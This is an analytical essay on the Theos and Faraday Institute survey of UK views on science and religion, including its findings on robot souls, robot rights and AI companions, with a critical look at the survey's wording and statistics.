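# Nick Spencer and Theos on science, religion and what the UK public thinks of AI

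## The research project of 2019 to 2021: who did it and how

Nick Spencer is a writer on science and religion and a senior fellow at Theos, a Christian think tank in London. From 2019 to 2022 he and his colleague Hannah Waite ran a study of science and religion in the United Kingdom, in partnership with the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge. They interviewed 101 experts and then commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 5,153 adults. Most of the survey was about evolution, cosmology, God and medical ethics, but a few statements were about artificial intelligence. 5% of respondents agreed that robots will one day have souls, and 17% agreed that robots will one day need human rights. Other statements covered whether people would accept a robot surgeon, a self-driving car or an AI companion.

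*'Science and Religion'* (Spencer and Waite, 2022) contains the main findings. Two shorter briefing papers (both Waite and Spencer, 2022) are about machines. *Spiritual Silicon* covers souls and rights, and *Drivers?* covers drivers, surgeons and companions.

### The institutions and the authors

Theos began work in November 2006. It describes itself as having a "broad Christian basis", holds that Christianity can contribute to the common good, and wants faith to have a place in public life. It takes no government, corporate or denominational money and relies on donations. The Faraday Institute is an interdisciplinary research institute that focuses mainly on the relationship between science and the Christian faith, though it also works with people of any faith or none. In Theos' *Men are twice as likely as women to consider an AI companion* (2022), the institute says part of its mission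 is to change attitudes towards science and faith.

The Templeton Religion Trust, a Nassau-based charitable trust that the investor Sir John Templeton chartered in 1984, funded the project. Its *About TRT* lists among the trust's aims "more spiritual information" and more of the benefits of religion, such as health and human harmony. According to the trust's grant record, *Mapping the landscape of science-religion conflict (in the UK)*, it gave the Faraday Institute £649,929 for the three years from September 2019.

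All three organisations think religion has something to offer. Two of them wrote the questionnaire with YouGov. YouGov collected the answers and Theos analysed them. Theos published the questionnaire and the data tables, so outsiders can check the wording and the arithmetic.

Spencer has written several books on the history of belief and unbelief, including *Atheists: The Origin of the Species* (2014) and *Magisteria* (2023), a history of science and religion. Waite joined Theos in 2019 to work on the project. She has a first degree in psychology and counselling and a doctorate in practical theology. The research network Science and Belief in Society lists neuroscience and consciousness among her interests. Keith Fox, at the Faraday Institute, was the grant's project leader and worked on the project with his colleague Paul Ewart.

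### Why the study began

The grant paid for research into what exactly people disagree about when they disagree about science and religion, as Spencer and Waite describe the brief. They thought earlier research had been narrower. In *Science and religion*, a Theos introduction to the project, they complained that American concerns had driven most of that work, so that "science" had come to mean Darwinism and "religion" fundamentalism.

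They also suspected that the perceived tension lay mainly in the status and nature of human beings, and less in God, miracles or the age of the earth, as Theos had argued in its 2019 report *Science and Religion: The Perils of Misperception*. The new questionnaire explored this idea at length, asking whether humans are "at heart spiritual beings" and whether the claims that humans are unique or have souls are compatible with science.

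In the 2000s the New Atheists, a group of writers of whom the biologist Richard Dawkins was the best known, argued that religion was harmful as well as false. Theos marked its launch with a telephone poll of 1,008 adults in Great Britain, which it reported in *Six out of ten think Christianity has an important role to play* (2006). In the poll, 42% agreed with Dawkins's view that faith is "one of the world's great evils", comparable to smallpox but harder to wipe out, and 44% disagreed. Humanists were delighted, and the British Humanist Association's *Theos poll gives hope to humanists* (2006) described Theos as the Bible Society's new think tank, said it had shot itself in the foot, and pointed out that the two-point gap was within the poll's margin of error.

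Spencer and Waite compare that 42% with a figure of 20% from their own survey, and conclude that the angry hostility of the New Atheist years is over. However, the two polls used different wording. The 2021 statement was "Religion is comparable to the smallpox virus but harder to eradicate", which replaces "faith" with "religion" and omits the reference to the world's great evils. This milder wording should attract more agreement. On the other hand, respondents in 2021 could choose "neither agree nor disagree", an option that tends to reduce both agreement and disagreement, whereas 86% of the 2006 sample had either agreed or disagreed. The second poll also differed in being online and including Northern Ireland. The drop from 42% to 20% is large enough that hostility probably did fall, but the size of the fall can't be measured from two polls that differ in these ways.

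### The interviews

Between autumn 2019 and autumn 2020, the team interviewed scientists, philosophers, sociologists, theologians and journalists, including the physicist Brian Cox, the philosopher A.C. Grayling and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield. Only one person on the published list, Kathleen Richardson of De Montfort University, has robots or AI in her job title.

The team chose interviewees for their expertise and sought a majority without religious belief, because it thought such people would more readily show where the tension lay. Waite (2021), in *Science and Religion*, counted 61 non-religious people or atheists among the first 80. In the final group, 63% were not religious, 31% were, and 6% did not say; 55% said they did not believe in God. The interviewers did not select people for their views on whether science and religion are compatible, and learned those views only after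 inviting them.

Each conversation followed a loose guide and lasted about an hour. The transcripts came to nearly a million words. The researchers read and reread them, and used the software NVivo to label passages with codes such as "brain sciences" or "conceptions of the human". They then split the broad codes into narrower ones, traced the links between them, and arrived at the six themes that organise the main report. Spencer and Waite acknowledge that other themes were possible.

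The interviews show the range of views among thoughtful people, but not how common each view is. Of the experts, 64% thought science and religion compatible, while in the survey of the public 30% thought so and 57% thought the opposite. Spencer and Waite grant that 101 interviews are not statistically reliable, but they read too much into them when they suggest that thinking harder about the subject moves people towards compatibility. They may be right, but the experts were also people willing to give an hour to a Christian think tank, and those who regard the subject as settled may have been more likely to decline.

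The headline percentages for the public depend heavily on where the authors drew the line. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 10, and the authors counted 1 to 5 as "incompatible", including anyone who chose 5 as the midpoint. In an earlier poll of 2,011 British adults for the same project, Theos used a scale from 0 to 10 and treated scores from 4 to 6 as middling. That poll found 37% for incompatible and 16% for compatible. Both polls lean towards incompatible.

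### From an interview to a survey question

The statement about robot souls started in one of these conversations, when an expert whom the report identifies only as number 7 asked, "can AI have a soul?" Spencer and Waite quote the question in their discussion of what people think human beings are, which they call "anthropology" in the theological sense. If science could take a human being apart completely, they ask, could engineers build one, and what rights or spiritual capacity would people then have to grant it?

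The survey reworded the expert's remark as "I believe that one day robots will have a soul" (the robot-soul question). "Robots" suggests machines with bodies, so a respondent might not think of software at all. The new wording also predicts that robots will have souls, whereas the remark only raised the possibility. Someone who believes that a machine could have a soul in principle, but that nobody will ever build such a machine, ought to answer yes to the expert and "disagree" to YouGov.

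A second statement, "I believe that one day we will have to extend human rights to robots", is the robot-rights question. YouGov showed both in a grid of ten statements, in random order. The other eight included wanting to live forever, wanting to be frozen after death, wanting a clone of oneself and being willing to take a pill that makes people good. For each, respondents chose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or said they did not know. A known weakness of this format is that some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. This would push agreement up, so it cannot explain a figure as low as 5%.

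### The survey

YouGov ran the survey online from 5 May to 13 June 2021, using its panel of more than 800,000 people in the UK who had agreed to take surveys. It emailed a general invitation to panel members chosen at random, and directed those who clicked to whichever survey most needed people like them, according to quotas. It then weighted the answers, counting some people slightly more and others slightly less, so that the sample matched the population on characteristics known from sources such as the census. The questionnaire had more than 200 questions and statements.

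Theos describes the sample as adults aged 18 and over, but the age bands in *Spiritual Silicon* start at 16. Field also gives the population as 16 and over in *Attitudes towards science and religion (4196)*, an entry in the academic catalogue British Religion in Numbers. The difference is too small to matter for the overall figures, but it affects the youngest group, whose answers on robots stand out most.

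The respondents' answers record what people thought before long conversations with machines became ordinary. Fieldwork ended over seventeen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few respondents can have held such a conversation, and many probably thought of a "robot" as something from a factory or a film.

### Soul, rights and consciousness

Theos's published questionnaire has no item on whether a machine could be conscious, feel pain or suffer. Consciousness appears only once, in a statement that the theory of evolution is "unable to explain human consciousness". The survey therefore doesn't show how many people in the UK thought in 2021 that AI might one day have experiences of its own, and its two robot questions don't measure this either.

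Answers to the robot-soul question do not show why people agreed or disagreed, because people mean different things by "soul" and the questionnaire did not define it. Some hold to substance dualism, the view that the soul is a separate, non-material thing joined to the body. Others use the word for a person's inner life or moral depth, and many do not believe in souls at all. A convinced materialist might expect robots to become conscious and still strongly disagree that they will have souls, since on that view nobody has one. A believer might give the same answer because they think only God gives souls.

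Waite and Spencer call the soul an amorphous concept and write, "We did not directly ask whether people believed in a soul". They use three indirect measures instead: belief in life after death, the question about spiritual beings, and whether people think a human soul is compatible with science. Respondents were told to answer the last question "irrespective of your own beliefs", so it measures their opinion about science but not whether they believe in souls.

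Rights are another separate question, since the law already gives some rights to companies, which feel nothing. "We will have to" is a forecast and doesn't express approval, so a person could expect robots to receive rights for practical or political reasons, or could think the change foolish but inevitable. Someone could also believe that a machine suffers and want to protect it without giving it *human* rights.

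### Four ways of measuring religion

Whether "religious people" differ from others on any of this depends on who counts as religious. The survey measured religion in four ways:

- **Affiliation:** whether people regard themselves as belonging to a religion. In the robot results 2,674 people were not religious, 1,651 were Christian and 481 belonged to other religions.
- **Belief in God:** a choice of six statements, from having no doubt that God exists to not believing in God.
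- **Practice:** how often people pray, read holy texts and attend services. The question on attendance referred to normal times, since the survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- **Attitude to holy texts:** one question on the Bible and one on the Qur'an, with answers from "the actual word of God", to be taken literally, to "an irrelevant collection of ancient myths". The authors call those who chose the first answer textual literalists.

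The measures overlap less than one might expect. In the sample, 60% of Muslims took the Qur'an literally, while only 5% of Christians took the Bible literally. Even among people who went to church at least once a fortnight, 21% did.

Different measures of religion can also give very different results for the same question. When the survey asked whether there is strong evidence for evolution, 3% of non-religious people and 5% of those who called themselves religious disagreed. The figure was much higher among people who attended services at least monthly (21%) and those who took the Bible literally (36%). A claim that religion does or does not affect views of robots is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

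### How exact the percentages are

Any survey percentage has a margin of error, the range around it that allows for chance in who happened to take part. For a simple random sample, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. For the 5% of 5,153 people who agreed with the robot-soul question, the sum is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 5,153), or about 0.006. That is 0.6 of a percentage point, a range from roughly 4.4% to 5.6%.

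The true uncertainty is larger. Weighting usually widens the margin of error because some people's answers count more than others'. The formula also doesn't account for how people who join an online panel may differ from people who never would, and a bigger sample doesn't correct this.

Figures for subgroups, such as women or weekly churchgoers, are less certain still because fewer people are in them. The robot results include 169 people who took the Bible literally. A figure of 5% in a group of that size has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, more than five times the margin for the whole sample.

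Waite and Spencer say the results they discuss are statistically significant at the 5% level unless they note otherwise. At that level, when no real difference exists, about one in twenty comparisons will still appear to show one. With more than 200 items and dozens of possible subgroups, some chance findings are almost certain, and surprising results in small groups are likely to be among them.

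## The 2022 reports: whether humans are more than biology

Spencer and Waite's main report came out in April 2022. Its subtitle, *Moving away from the shallow end*, comes from a joke that the debate is like a swimming pool, where all the noise is at the shallow end. Spencer and Waite argue that evolution, the Big Bang and neuroscience have taken up too much of the argument about science and religion. They think disagreements on these subjects rest on deeper ones, such as what counts as knowledge and what a human being is. They don't claim that science and religion are in harmony, and they expect some readers to still think the two incompatible after working through the deeper questions.

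### Conflict in general and with particular sciences

The argument begins with a mismatch in the survey. When the question was about science and religion in general, respondents leaned towards "incompatible" by 57% to 30%, with about 13% not sure. At the extremes, 22% saw strong incompatibility and 7% strong compatibility. Opinion was more balanced when the survey asked whether particular sciences make it "hard to be religious":

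| Science | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The Big Bang theory | 39% | 31% |
| Astronomy and cosmology | 36% | 36% |
| Medical science | 32% | 40% |
| Neuroscience | 28% | 39% |
| Chemistry | 28% | 37% |
| Geology | 28% | 35% |
| Psychology | 25% | 40% |
| Climate science | 24% | 44% |

Only the Big Bang drew more agreement than disagreement. Spencer and Waite conclude that the public sees a "conflict of image rather than substance".

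However, the two questions measure different things. Someone can think that religious claims contradict science and still know that many chemists go to church. Theos ran a fairer test by asking parts of the sample the same question with "religion" replaced by "faith", "Christianity" or "Islam". For science and faith, 47% chose incompatible and 41% compatible, according to Christian Today's *Half of Brits think science and Christianity are incompatible*. The word "religion" therefore seems to account for some of the perceived conflict, but not all of it.

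Independent research also suggests that how much conflict people see between science and religion depends on the subject. In *Content Matters*, Leicht, Sharp and colleagues (2021) ran three studies in the UK and Canada with 1,506 participants. They found that perceptions of conflict fell into two separate areas: big-picture explanation, such as where human life came from, and practical dealings with the world, such as treating mental illness. Atheists saw the most conflict and religious people the least.

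Opinion in the United States is more evenly split but follows a similar pattern by belief. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of American adults thought science and religion were mostly in conflict, while 47% thought they were mostly compatible. More religious adults were more likely to choose "compatible".

Some news reports got the British figures wrong. Church Times' *Young choose not to fight the old science v. religion battle* (2022) put the share who thought science and religion incompatible at "more than 80 per cent", but lower down gave 57%, "26 per cent strongly so". The writer probably added the two numbers to get 83%, but the 57% already includes the people who felt strongly. Four days later, Spencer, one of the researchers, gave the correct figures in the same newspaper in *‘Science and religion’ is not a zero-sum game* (2022). The Christian Today article mistakenly gives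 37% instead of 30% for the share who thought science and religion compatible.

### Whether deeper thought leads to compatibility

Among the experts, 64% chose "compatible", compared with 30% of the public. Spencer and Waite attribute this gap to deeper thought. However, every expert gave a view, while some of the public were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure raises the public's figure to 35%, which makes the gap slightly smaller.

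A gap of 29 points remains, but the experts were unusual in more than their willingness to be interviewed. Several held academic posts in "science and religion" or in science and theology, and people who think the two have nothing to offer each other are unlikely to enter that field. These experts may have believed that science and religion were compatible before they spent years studying them.

The survey offers a partial check. Waite (2022), in *The Nones*, a second report from the project, sorted the non-religious respondents into three groups by their beliefs and practices. "Spiritual Nones" are open to the supernatural, "Campaigning Nones" are hostile to religion, and "Tolerant Nones" are mostly atheists who see some value in it. If learning more about science led people towards compatibility, the groups that knew most should have been the least likely to say that science disproves the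 Bible. The results were different:

| Group | High science knowledge score | Agree that science disproves the Bible |
|---|---|---|
| Spiritual Nones | 31% | 33% |
| Tolerant Nones | 61% | 55% |
| Campaigning Nones | 57% | 78% |

These figures do not support Spencer and Waite's idea, but they do not refute it either, because scoring well on science questions is different from thinking hard about religion, and the beliefs that define the groups also affect what people say about the Bible.

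### The six dimensions

From the interviews, Spencer and Waite drew six "dimensions" of the debate. For each they describe a shallow version, usually a choice between two extremes, which they want people to move beyond:

- **Epistemology:** how people know what they think they know. The shallow version sets faith against fact.
- **Metaphysics:** what reality is fundamentally like. The shallow version sets the natural against the supernatural.
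- **Hermeneutics:** how to read texts, especially holy ones. The shallow version sets literal readings against metaphorical ones.
- **Anthropology:** what a human being is. The shallow version sets the material against the spiritual.
- **Ethics:** what is good, and what counts as progress. The shallow version sets good scientists against bad believers.
- **Politics:** who decides on shared moral questions. The shallow version is the complaint that scientists are "playing God".

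Spencer reworked this list in a 2025 book. When the report came out, he wrote in a blog post that people's answers to the six questions "shape, indeed dictate" their answers on evolution and the Big Bang. The published figures on epistemology, which concern science and religion in general, show a much weaker link. Among all respondents with an opinion, 65% thought science and religion incompatible, compared with 69% of those who agreed that science is the only way to get reliable knowledge about the world.

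The difference was much larger among the 17% who agreed that "science ultimately needs faith to work", 60% of whom thought science and religion compatible. But the two questions are almost the same, since agreeing that science needs faith implies that science and faith go together.

Michael Parsons supports the six dimensions in *Never in the Shallow End*, a paper he gave at an Oxford conference on the theologian Alister McGrath in July 2022 and later published in *Science & Christian Belief*. Parsons (2023) connects the dimensions with McGrath's use of the philosopher Mary Midgley's idea that people need "multiple maps of meaning" to understand the world, and asks what this implies for Christian mission. His interest is theological, and his support is not evidence that the dimensions cause people's views on evolution.

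### The spiritual-beings question

Anthropology, or the view of the human, matters most of the six for what people think about machines. The survey's main measure of it was agreement with the statement "Humans are at heart spiritual beings". 49% of respondents agreed (50% in a footnote) and 15% disagreed. The rest took neither side or did not know.

Among the 2,705 non-religious people, 36% agreed, compared with 49% of the whole sample. Spencer and Waite say the 36% shows that the question was not simply measuring religion. They are right, but the link with religion is still strong, since these figures imply that about 63% of everyone else agreed.

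It is less clear what people meant by "spiritual". Theos put the statement in a list "about religion" that also included "Religion is a form of child abuse", so some respondents may have taken "spiritual" to mean "religious". Others may have had in mind a need for meaning or a capacity for awe, both of which could have evolved. Only 37% of the public said they definitely or probably believed in life after death, so at least 12% must have called humans spiritual without saying that they believed in an afterlife. The 49% who called humans spiritual are therefore not a measure of how many people think humans have an immortal soul, or even of how many think humans are more than biology.

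Waite found that 61% of Spiritual Nones agreed with the statement, but the figure was high partly because the statement was one of the 21 items she used to form the groups. She also suggests that some non-religious people believe in a soul that stays on earth as a ghost, and that this may be how they understand life after death. That may be true of some, but 27% of the non-religious believed in ghosts and only 20% in life after death. So at least a quarter of those who believed in ghosts did not say they believed in life after death.

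### Evolution and human consciousness

Spencer and Waite argue that people who reject evolution do so mainly to protect an idea of what humans are, and less because they read creation stories literally. As evidence they use a follow-up question to 428 people who had said they had difficulty believing in evolution. Respondents could tick several reasons:

| "I find it difficult to believe that..." | Share |
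|---|---|
| humans and apes share a common ancestor | 36% |
| humans evolved | 34% |
| all life, including humans, has a common origin | 28% |
| animals evolved | 15% |
| plants have evolved | 12% |

Some respondents objected to evolution because they thought the difference between humans and other living things was too large to be chance. Human evolution clearly troubled them more than the evolution of animals or plants, but the question does not show why. Someone might object because evolution seems to lower human dignity, or because Genesis describes God making the first humans separately. None of the listed reasons mentioned God or a holy text, so respondents could give a religious reason only by ticking "other". How people read holy texts is still a strong possible explanation, because rejection of evolution was far less common among people who thought the Bible inspired but not always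 literal (11%) than among those who took holy texts literally.

Spencer and Waite offer weaker evidence when they write that 80% of people accepted that plants and animals developed from simpler life forms, but that agreement "crashed to 28%" for human consciousness. The 28% are people who disagreed with the statement "The theory of evolution is unable to explain human consciousness". Another 27% agreed with it, and the remaining 45% or so took neither side or did not know. On a similar statement about morality, 28% agreed and 27% disagreed.

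The 80% and the 28% cannot be compared, because one statement is about whether something happened and the other is about how much a theory explains. A person can be certain that humans evolved and still doubt that evolution explains why they have experiences. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom some of the interviewees mentioned, raised doubts of this kind without appealing to the supernatural. The statements are also worded in opposite directions, since people had to reject a negative one to count among the 28%. The questionnaire contained a much better match for the 80%, "Humans have developed over time from simpler life forms", but Spencer and Waite do not give its result. On consciousness, the public was evenly divided and often undecided, and the figures show no sign of a collapse in support for evolution.

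### Which belief comes first

People who see humans as spiritual beings are less likely to think that science is the only way of getting reliable knowledge about the world. Of those who agreed that humans are spiritual beings, 51% held this view of science, compared with 57% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed and 71% of those who disagreed. The link is loose, since about half of the people who called humans spiritual still held this view.

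Spencer and Waite think people's views of humans and of knowledge influence each other, but that "perhaps even primarily" the view of humans shapes the view of knowledge. Their figures are correlations, so they can't establish the direction of influence. In *The Nones*, later in 2022, Waite suggests the reverse, that Spiritual Nones may be open to the spiritual *because* they accept several kinds of knowledge.

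Religion could also produce both views. A religious upbringing might teach a child that people have souls and that God reveals truths science cannot discover. The survey recorded upbringing and belief in God, so researchers could start by comparing people who are alike in both. Even then, because each person answered all the questions at once, the survey cannot show which belief came first. Researchers would need to follow the same people over several years to find out.

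The outside evidence that Spencer and Waite cite has the same problem. The American sociologist John Evans found that the more people accepted a purely biological definition of humans, the more willing they were to approve of buying kidneys from the poor. This is also a correlation, and people's moral views may have affected which definition they accepted.

### Beyond material and spiritual

According to Spencer and Waite, many people think they must choose between seeing humans as entirely material and accepting substance dualism, in which God has put a soul into the body. One interviewee called the immortal soul "a completely anti-scientific concept", and another thought dualism was a habit of mind that children show from the age of three or four.

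Several religious interviewees rejected dualism too. One said the soul was a Greek idea imposed on the Bible, and a theologian who identified as a physicalist said minds are "made of brain and body". Another theologian reported the view that the soul is "an aspect of the human being, not a part".

This last idea treats the spiritual as an emergent property, a feature of the whole person that arises from how the material parts are organised. Spencer and Waite compare it to a sense of humour, which people really do have even though nobody expects to find a separate humorous substance in the brain. If the spiritual is like this, people who find the idea of an implanted soul absurd don't have to be materialists for that reason.

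Emergence removes one conflict with science, but it implies that a spiritual property would end when the brain dies, just as a sense of humour does. It could return only if God later restored the person, as in the Christian belief in resurrection. Emergence therefore removes the main attraction of a soul for believers who want one because it survives death by its own nature. A materialist can also agree that humour and morality arise from the brain and see no reason to call either spiritual.

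Emergence also makes it hard to say when spiritual life began. Some interviewees wondered about Neanderthals, and one thought they had believed the dead went somewhere, but had no idea where. Other interviewees accepted neither dualism nor emergence. One said the self is a construction and that "there's nobody in there". A philosopher defended panpsychism, the view that even fundamental particles have a very simple form of experience, so consciousness does not first appear in brains.

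Spencer and Waite acknowledge that many believers are dualists, but they met no scientist who thought dualism was compatible with science. The survey did not ask the public to choose between dualism and emergence, so nobody knows how the 49% who called humans spiritual would divide between the two views.

### From taking humans apart to building them

The choice between dualism and emergence affects the answer to Spencer and Waite's question about building a human being. Understanding how something works does not guarantee that anyone can make it. Astronomers understand a good deal about stars, for example, but nobody can build one. If engineers did copy a human being in every material detail, a dualist could say that the copy has no soul, because the soul is not material, though God might choose to give it one.

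Someone who believes in emergence can't give that answer. If the right organisation of matter is enough for spiritual life, an exact copy should have spiritual life too, whoever made it. Emergence leaves open whether a computer or a robot could have it, because spiritual life might depend on living cells, or on having a body and growing up among other people. Theologians who give up the separate soul to reconcile their beliefs with neuroscience therefore also give up the simplest reason for thinking that a machine could never have one. In *Spiritual Silicon*, Waite and Spencer present the public's answers about spiritual beings alongside its answers about robot souls.

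## The 2022 briefing papers: robot souls, robot rights and AI companions

Very few people in the 2021 survey expected robots to have souls. In *Spiritual Silicon*, Waite and Spencer report that 5% agreed with the robot-soul statement and 75% disagreed, with 51% of all respondents disagreeing strongly. On the robot-rights question, 17% agreed and 56% disagreed.

Waite and Spencer introduce the two questions together because some writers see human rights as a secular replacement for the soul, a way of treating every person as sacred without religious belief. The public did not treat rights and souls as equivalent. At least 12% of the sample, and most of those who expected robots to have rights, must have expected rights without souls.

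The difference may be because more people reject the idea of a soul than reject human rights. Waite and Spencer could not check this because earlier polls on the soul gave such different results. In a 2009 BBC survey, 70% of people believed in the soul, while in a 2016 YouGov survey, 23% definitely believed in "an everlasting soul" and 37% definitely did not.

### Differences between groups

Age made the clearest difference. People under 40 were more likely than older people to agree with both statements, and 27% of those under 30 expected that robots would need human rights. Men were more likely than women to expect this (21% against 13%). Women said "don't know" slightly more often, but the gap remains without those answers (24% against 15%).

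Agreement on rights also rose with science education, from 11% of people with no science qualification to 21% of those with an A level and 26% of those with a master's degree. Among people with a science doctorate it was 25%, but there were only 78 of them, so the margin of error is almost ten points either way. Agreement varied about as much with confidence, from 10% of people with low confidence in their knowledge of science to 25% of those who were highly confident.

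Religious affiliation made little difference to either answer. People who were sure that God exists were slightly more resistant to both ideas. Waite and Spencer also say that people who pray often were slightly more likely to reject robot souls, which is true but misses something:

| How often people pray | Agree that robots will have souls | Disagree | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
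| Never | 5% | 74% | 21% |
| Occasionally | 5% | 76% | 18% |
| At least weekly | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The people who prayed most were more likely to disagree because fewer of them were undecided. Among those who took a side, 93% or 94% of each group disagreed. A small difference remains on rights, where 25% of those who never prayed agreed, compared with 20% of those who prayed at least weekly, again among people who took a side.

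### Opposite reasons for the same answer

People with definite views on life after death, whether they believed in it or not, were the most likely to strongly disagree that robots will have souls. The figure was 62% among those who definitely believed in life after death and 59% among those who definitely did not. Strong disagreement was also most common among people who either strongly agreed or strongly disagreed that humans are spiritual beings.

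The believers probably think only humans have souls, while the disbelievers probably think nobody has one. The 75% who disagreed therefore don't all see a deep difference between humans and machines, since some may think neither has a soul. Waite and Spencer conclude that disbelief in the soul explains only part of the rejection.

Some of the pattern may also come from how people use a five-point scale. A person who ticks "definitely" on one question may be inclined to tick "strongly" on the next, whatever it is about. A third briefing paper, *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022), found the same pattern in answers about being frozen after death and revived centuries later. Excluding "don't know" answers, 67% of firm believers in life after death and 61% of firm disbelievers strongly rejected the idea, compared with 47% and 49% of people who were less sure either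 way. Waite and Spencer suggest that how strongly people held their views mattered as well as what those views were.

The effects are also similar in size. Firm believers were 12 points above average in strongly rejecting freezing and 11 points above in strongly rejecting robot souls. For firm disbelievers, the figures were 6 and 8. Beliefs about death give people real reasons to want or refuse freezing, so a statement unrelated to death or souls, such as the one about self-driving cars, would be a better test.

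In *Yes, the machines are starting to think for themselves*, an account of the panel discussion that launched the paper, Pepinster writes that Theos deliberately left the meaning of "soul" open to keep the question clear. The panel soon moved on to consciousness. Mark Vernon, who worked on a research project about spiritual intelligence, said no computer had ever felt amazed at what it was doing. Eve Poole, then interim chief executive of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, replied, "We don't know that!" David Midgley, a Buddhist teacher, said that people know nothing about the subjective experiences of machines and so have no reason to believe in them. The survey had no question on this disagreement.

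### The textual literalists

The oddest result in *Spiritual Silicon* is that textual literalists were more likely than other people to expect robots to have souls. Everyone in the survey answered a question about the Bible and another about the Qur'an, whatever their own religion:

| View of the text | Bible: agree on robot souls | Number of people | Qur'an: agree on robot souls | Number of people |
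|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word of God, literally true | 12% | 169 | 11% | 149 |
| Inspired, but not all literal | 5% | 1,016 | 9% | 314 |
| Useful guidance, not God's word | 6% | 1,206 | 7% | 635 |

Chance could easily explain the Qur'an result. The first two groups differ by 2 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points.

The Bible result is harder to dismiss, because the margins of error do not overlap. The 12% figure, from 169 people, has a range of about 7% to 17%, while the 5% for the "inspired" group has a range of about 4% to 6%. However, 12% of 169 is about 20 people, and 5% would have been 8 or 9, so the finding depends on about a dozen respondents. Waite and Spencer also made many other comparisons, by age, belief, prayer, education and more, so this one may be a chance finding.

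The 2022 briefing papers suggest that literalists may believe God can "ensoul" anything God chooses. The computer scientist Alan Turing, an atheist, made a similar point in 1950, according to Eternity News' *Hey Siri, did Jesus come to save the robots too?* He told people who said machines could not think because thinking is a function of the soul that their argument put a serious limit on God's power.

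But God being able to give a robot a soul would only show that robots *could* have souls, and the survey statement said that they *will*. The explanation also doesn't fit the other results well, because people who are certain that God exists presumably think God could do this too, yet they were slightly less likely than others to accept robot souls.

Age may have contributed. Most of the 149 Qur'an literalists must have been Muslim, since 60% of Muslims in the sample, about 136 people, took the Qur'an literally. British Muslims are younger on average than the rest of the population, and younger people were more open to robot souls.

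The Bible literalists are harder to explain. Only 5% of the 1,651 Christians, or about 83 people, took the Bible literally, so roughly half of the 169 literalists did not call themselves Christian. Some of them may have answered carelessly. Theos's questionnaire lists the literalist answer first, and it lists "strongly agree" first for the robot statements, so anyone who kept clicking the first option would look like a literalist who expected robots to have souls. But they would also have agreed with the statements about robot rights and AI companions, and Bible literalists were more resistant than others to both. This counts against carelessness but does not rule it out, since a dozen careless answers could go unnoticed among 150 sincere ones.

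Waite and Spencer warn that the result may be an anomaly. Pepinster repeats the result without the warning and adds that literalists "no doubt" expected robots to become more like thinking humans, though nothing in the survey shows that they expected this.

### Cars, surgeons and companions

The second paper on machines, *Drivers?*, is about which machines people would accept in their own lives. Waite and Spencer found that 56% would be reluctant to get into a self-driving car and 7% would prefer a robot surgeon to a human one. They also found that 20% would consider getting an AI companion and 53% would not.

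These figures shouldn't be used to rank the three technologies, because the statements measured different things. The car statement was about reluctance and the companion statement about willingness to consider something, but the surgeon statement was about preference, which is a much stricter test. Someone who would accept either kind of surgeon had no reason to agree with it. Waite and Spencer point this out, and note that 37% of people took neither side or did not know. The 56% who disagreed that they would prefer a robot surgeon may include people with no preference, but Kolirin, in *Drivers, doctors, friends … will AI replace them all?*, a report of the panel discussion on the paper, writes that 56% preferred a human.

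It's also unclear what people meant by "companion". Waite and Spencer say some may have thought of a robot pet or a voice assistant such as Alexa, and others of a humanoid like the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, which came out in the year of the survey.

### Practical objections and objections in principle

Waite and Spencer distinguish between practical objections to using a machine and objections in principle. Practical objections are about competence. For example, people may doubt that a robot could cope with a complication during surgery. These objections should weaken as machines improve, but an objection in principle would remain even if the machine did the job perfectly.

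They think driving is a task, and surgery largely is too, but companionship is not. A surgery patient is vulnerable, and may feel more cared for by a surgeon who is vulnerable too. They argue that vulnerability is mutual in friendship, and that this may permanently rule out AI as a friend. They seem to mean that friends can hurt and lose each other, and that part of what a friend gives is a willingness to take that risk. If a machine has nothing to lose, it can't give this, however well it talks.

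This is a reasonable account of friendship, but it applies less clearly to companionship in general. People value therapists and carers whose vulnerability they hardly see. A person could enjoy an AI companion without thinking of it as a friend. The argument also depends on machines being unable to suffer or lose anything, so anyone who thinks a future machine could be harmed has less reason to accept it.

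The survey did not include a question about reasons, so it can't show how many people had an objection of this kind. People refused companions about as often as cars, whereas one might expect them to refuse companions much more often if objections in principle were common. This is weak evidence, because the wording differed.

Waite and Spencer do not think public resistance will keep AI companions away. They point out that most people would rather speak to a human when they call customer service, but companies automated their phone lines anyway because it was cheaper. Beth Singler, an AI researcher at Cambridge who was on the panel Kolirin describes, doubted that AI companions would satisfy people, since an AI that presents itself as the perfect friend "may not be good enough for us".

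### Whether religion matters less than sex or age

*Drivers?* opens with a summary that says religion makes "not much of a difference". The gaps are smaller than those between men and women, but two of them are not negligible:

| Statement | Men | Women | Non-religious | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to get into a self-driving car | 47% | 64% | 53% | 65% |
| Would consider an AI companion | 28% | 13% | 24% | 14% |

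Muslims (16%) were about as open to an AI companion as Christians, though the sample included only 226 Muslims. People who attended services at least fortnightly were less open to one (14%) than those who never attended (21%). Neither religion nor age made a difference to whether people would prefer a robot surgeon, but 10% of men would, compared with 4% of women.

Age mattered more than religion for AI companions. Among people under 30, 29% would consider one, compared with 10% of those over 60. For cars, 45% of people under 30 were reluctant, compared with 56% of the whole sample.

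These comparisons take one characteristic at a time, so the gap between Christians and non-religious people includes any effect of Christians being older on average and more often women. Waite and Spencer acknowledge the problem with age when they discuss cars, but do not adjust for it. In a separate paper on gender, they split the sample by both religion and gender, and found that non-religious men were still more likely than non-religious women to see science and religion as highly incompatible. They did not split the sample this way for the AI questions.

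In that paper, men made up 54% of non-religious people and 44% of religious people. Men and women differed by 15 points on AI companions, so the different shares of men would explain only roughly 1.5 points of the 10-point gap the survey found between religious and non-religious people.

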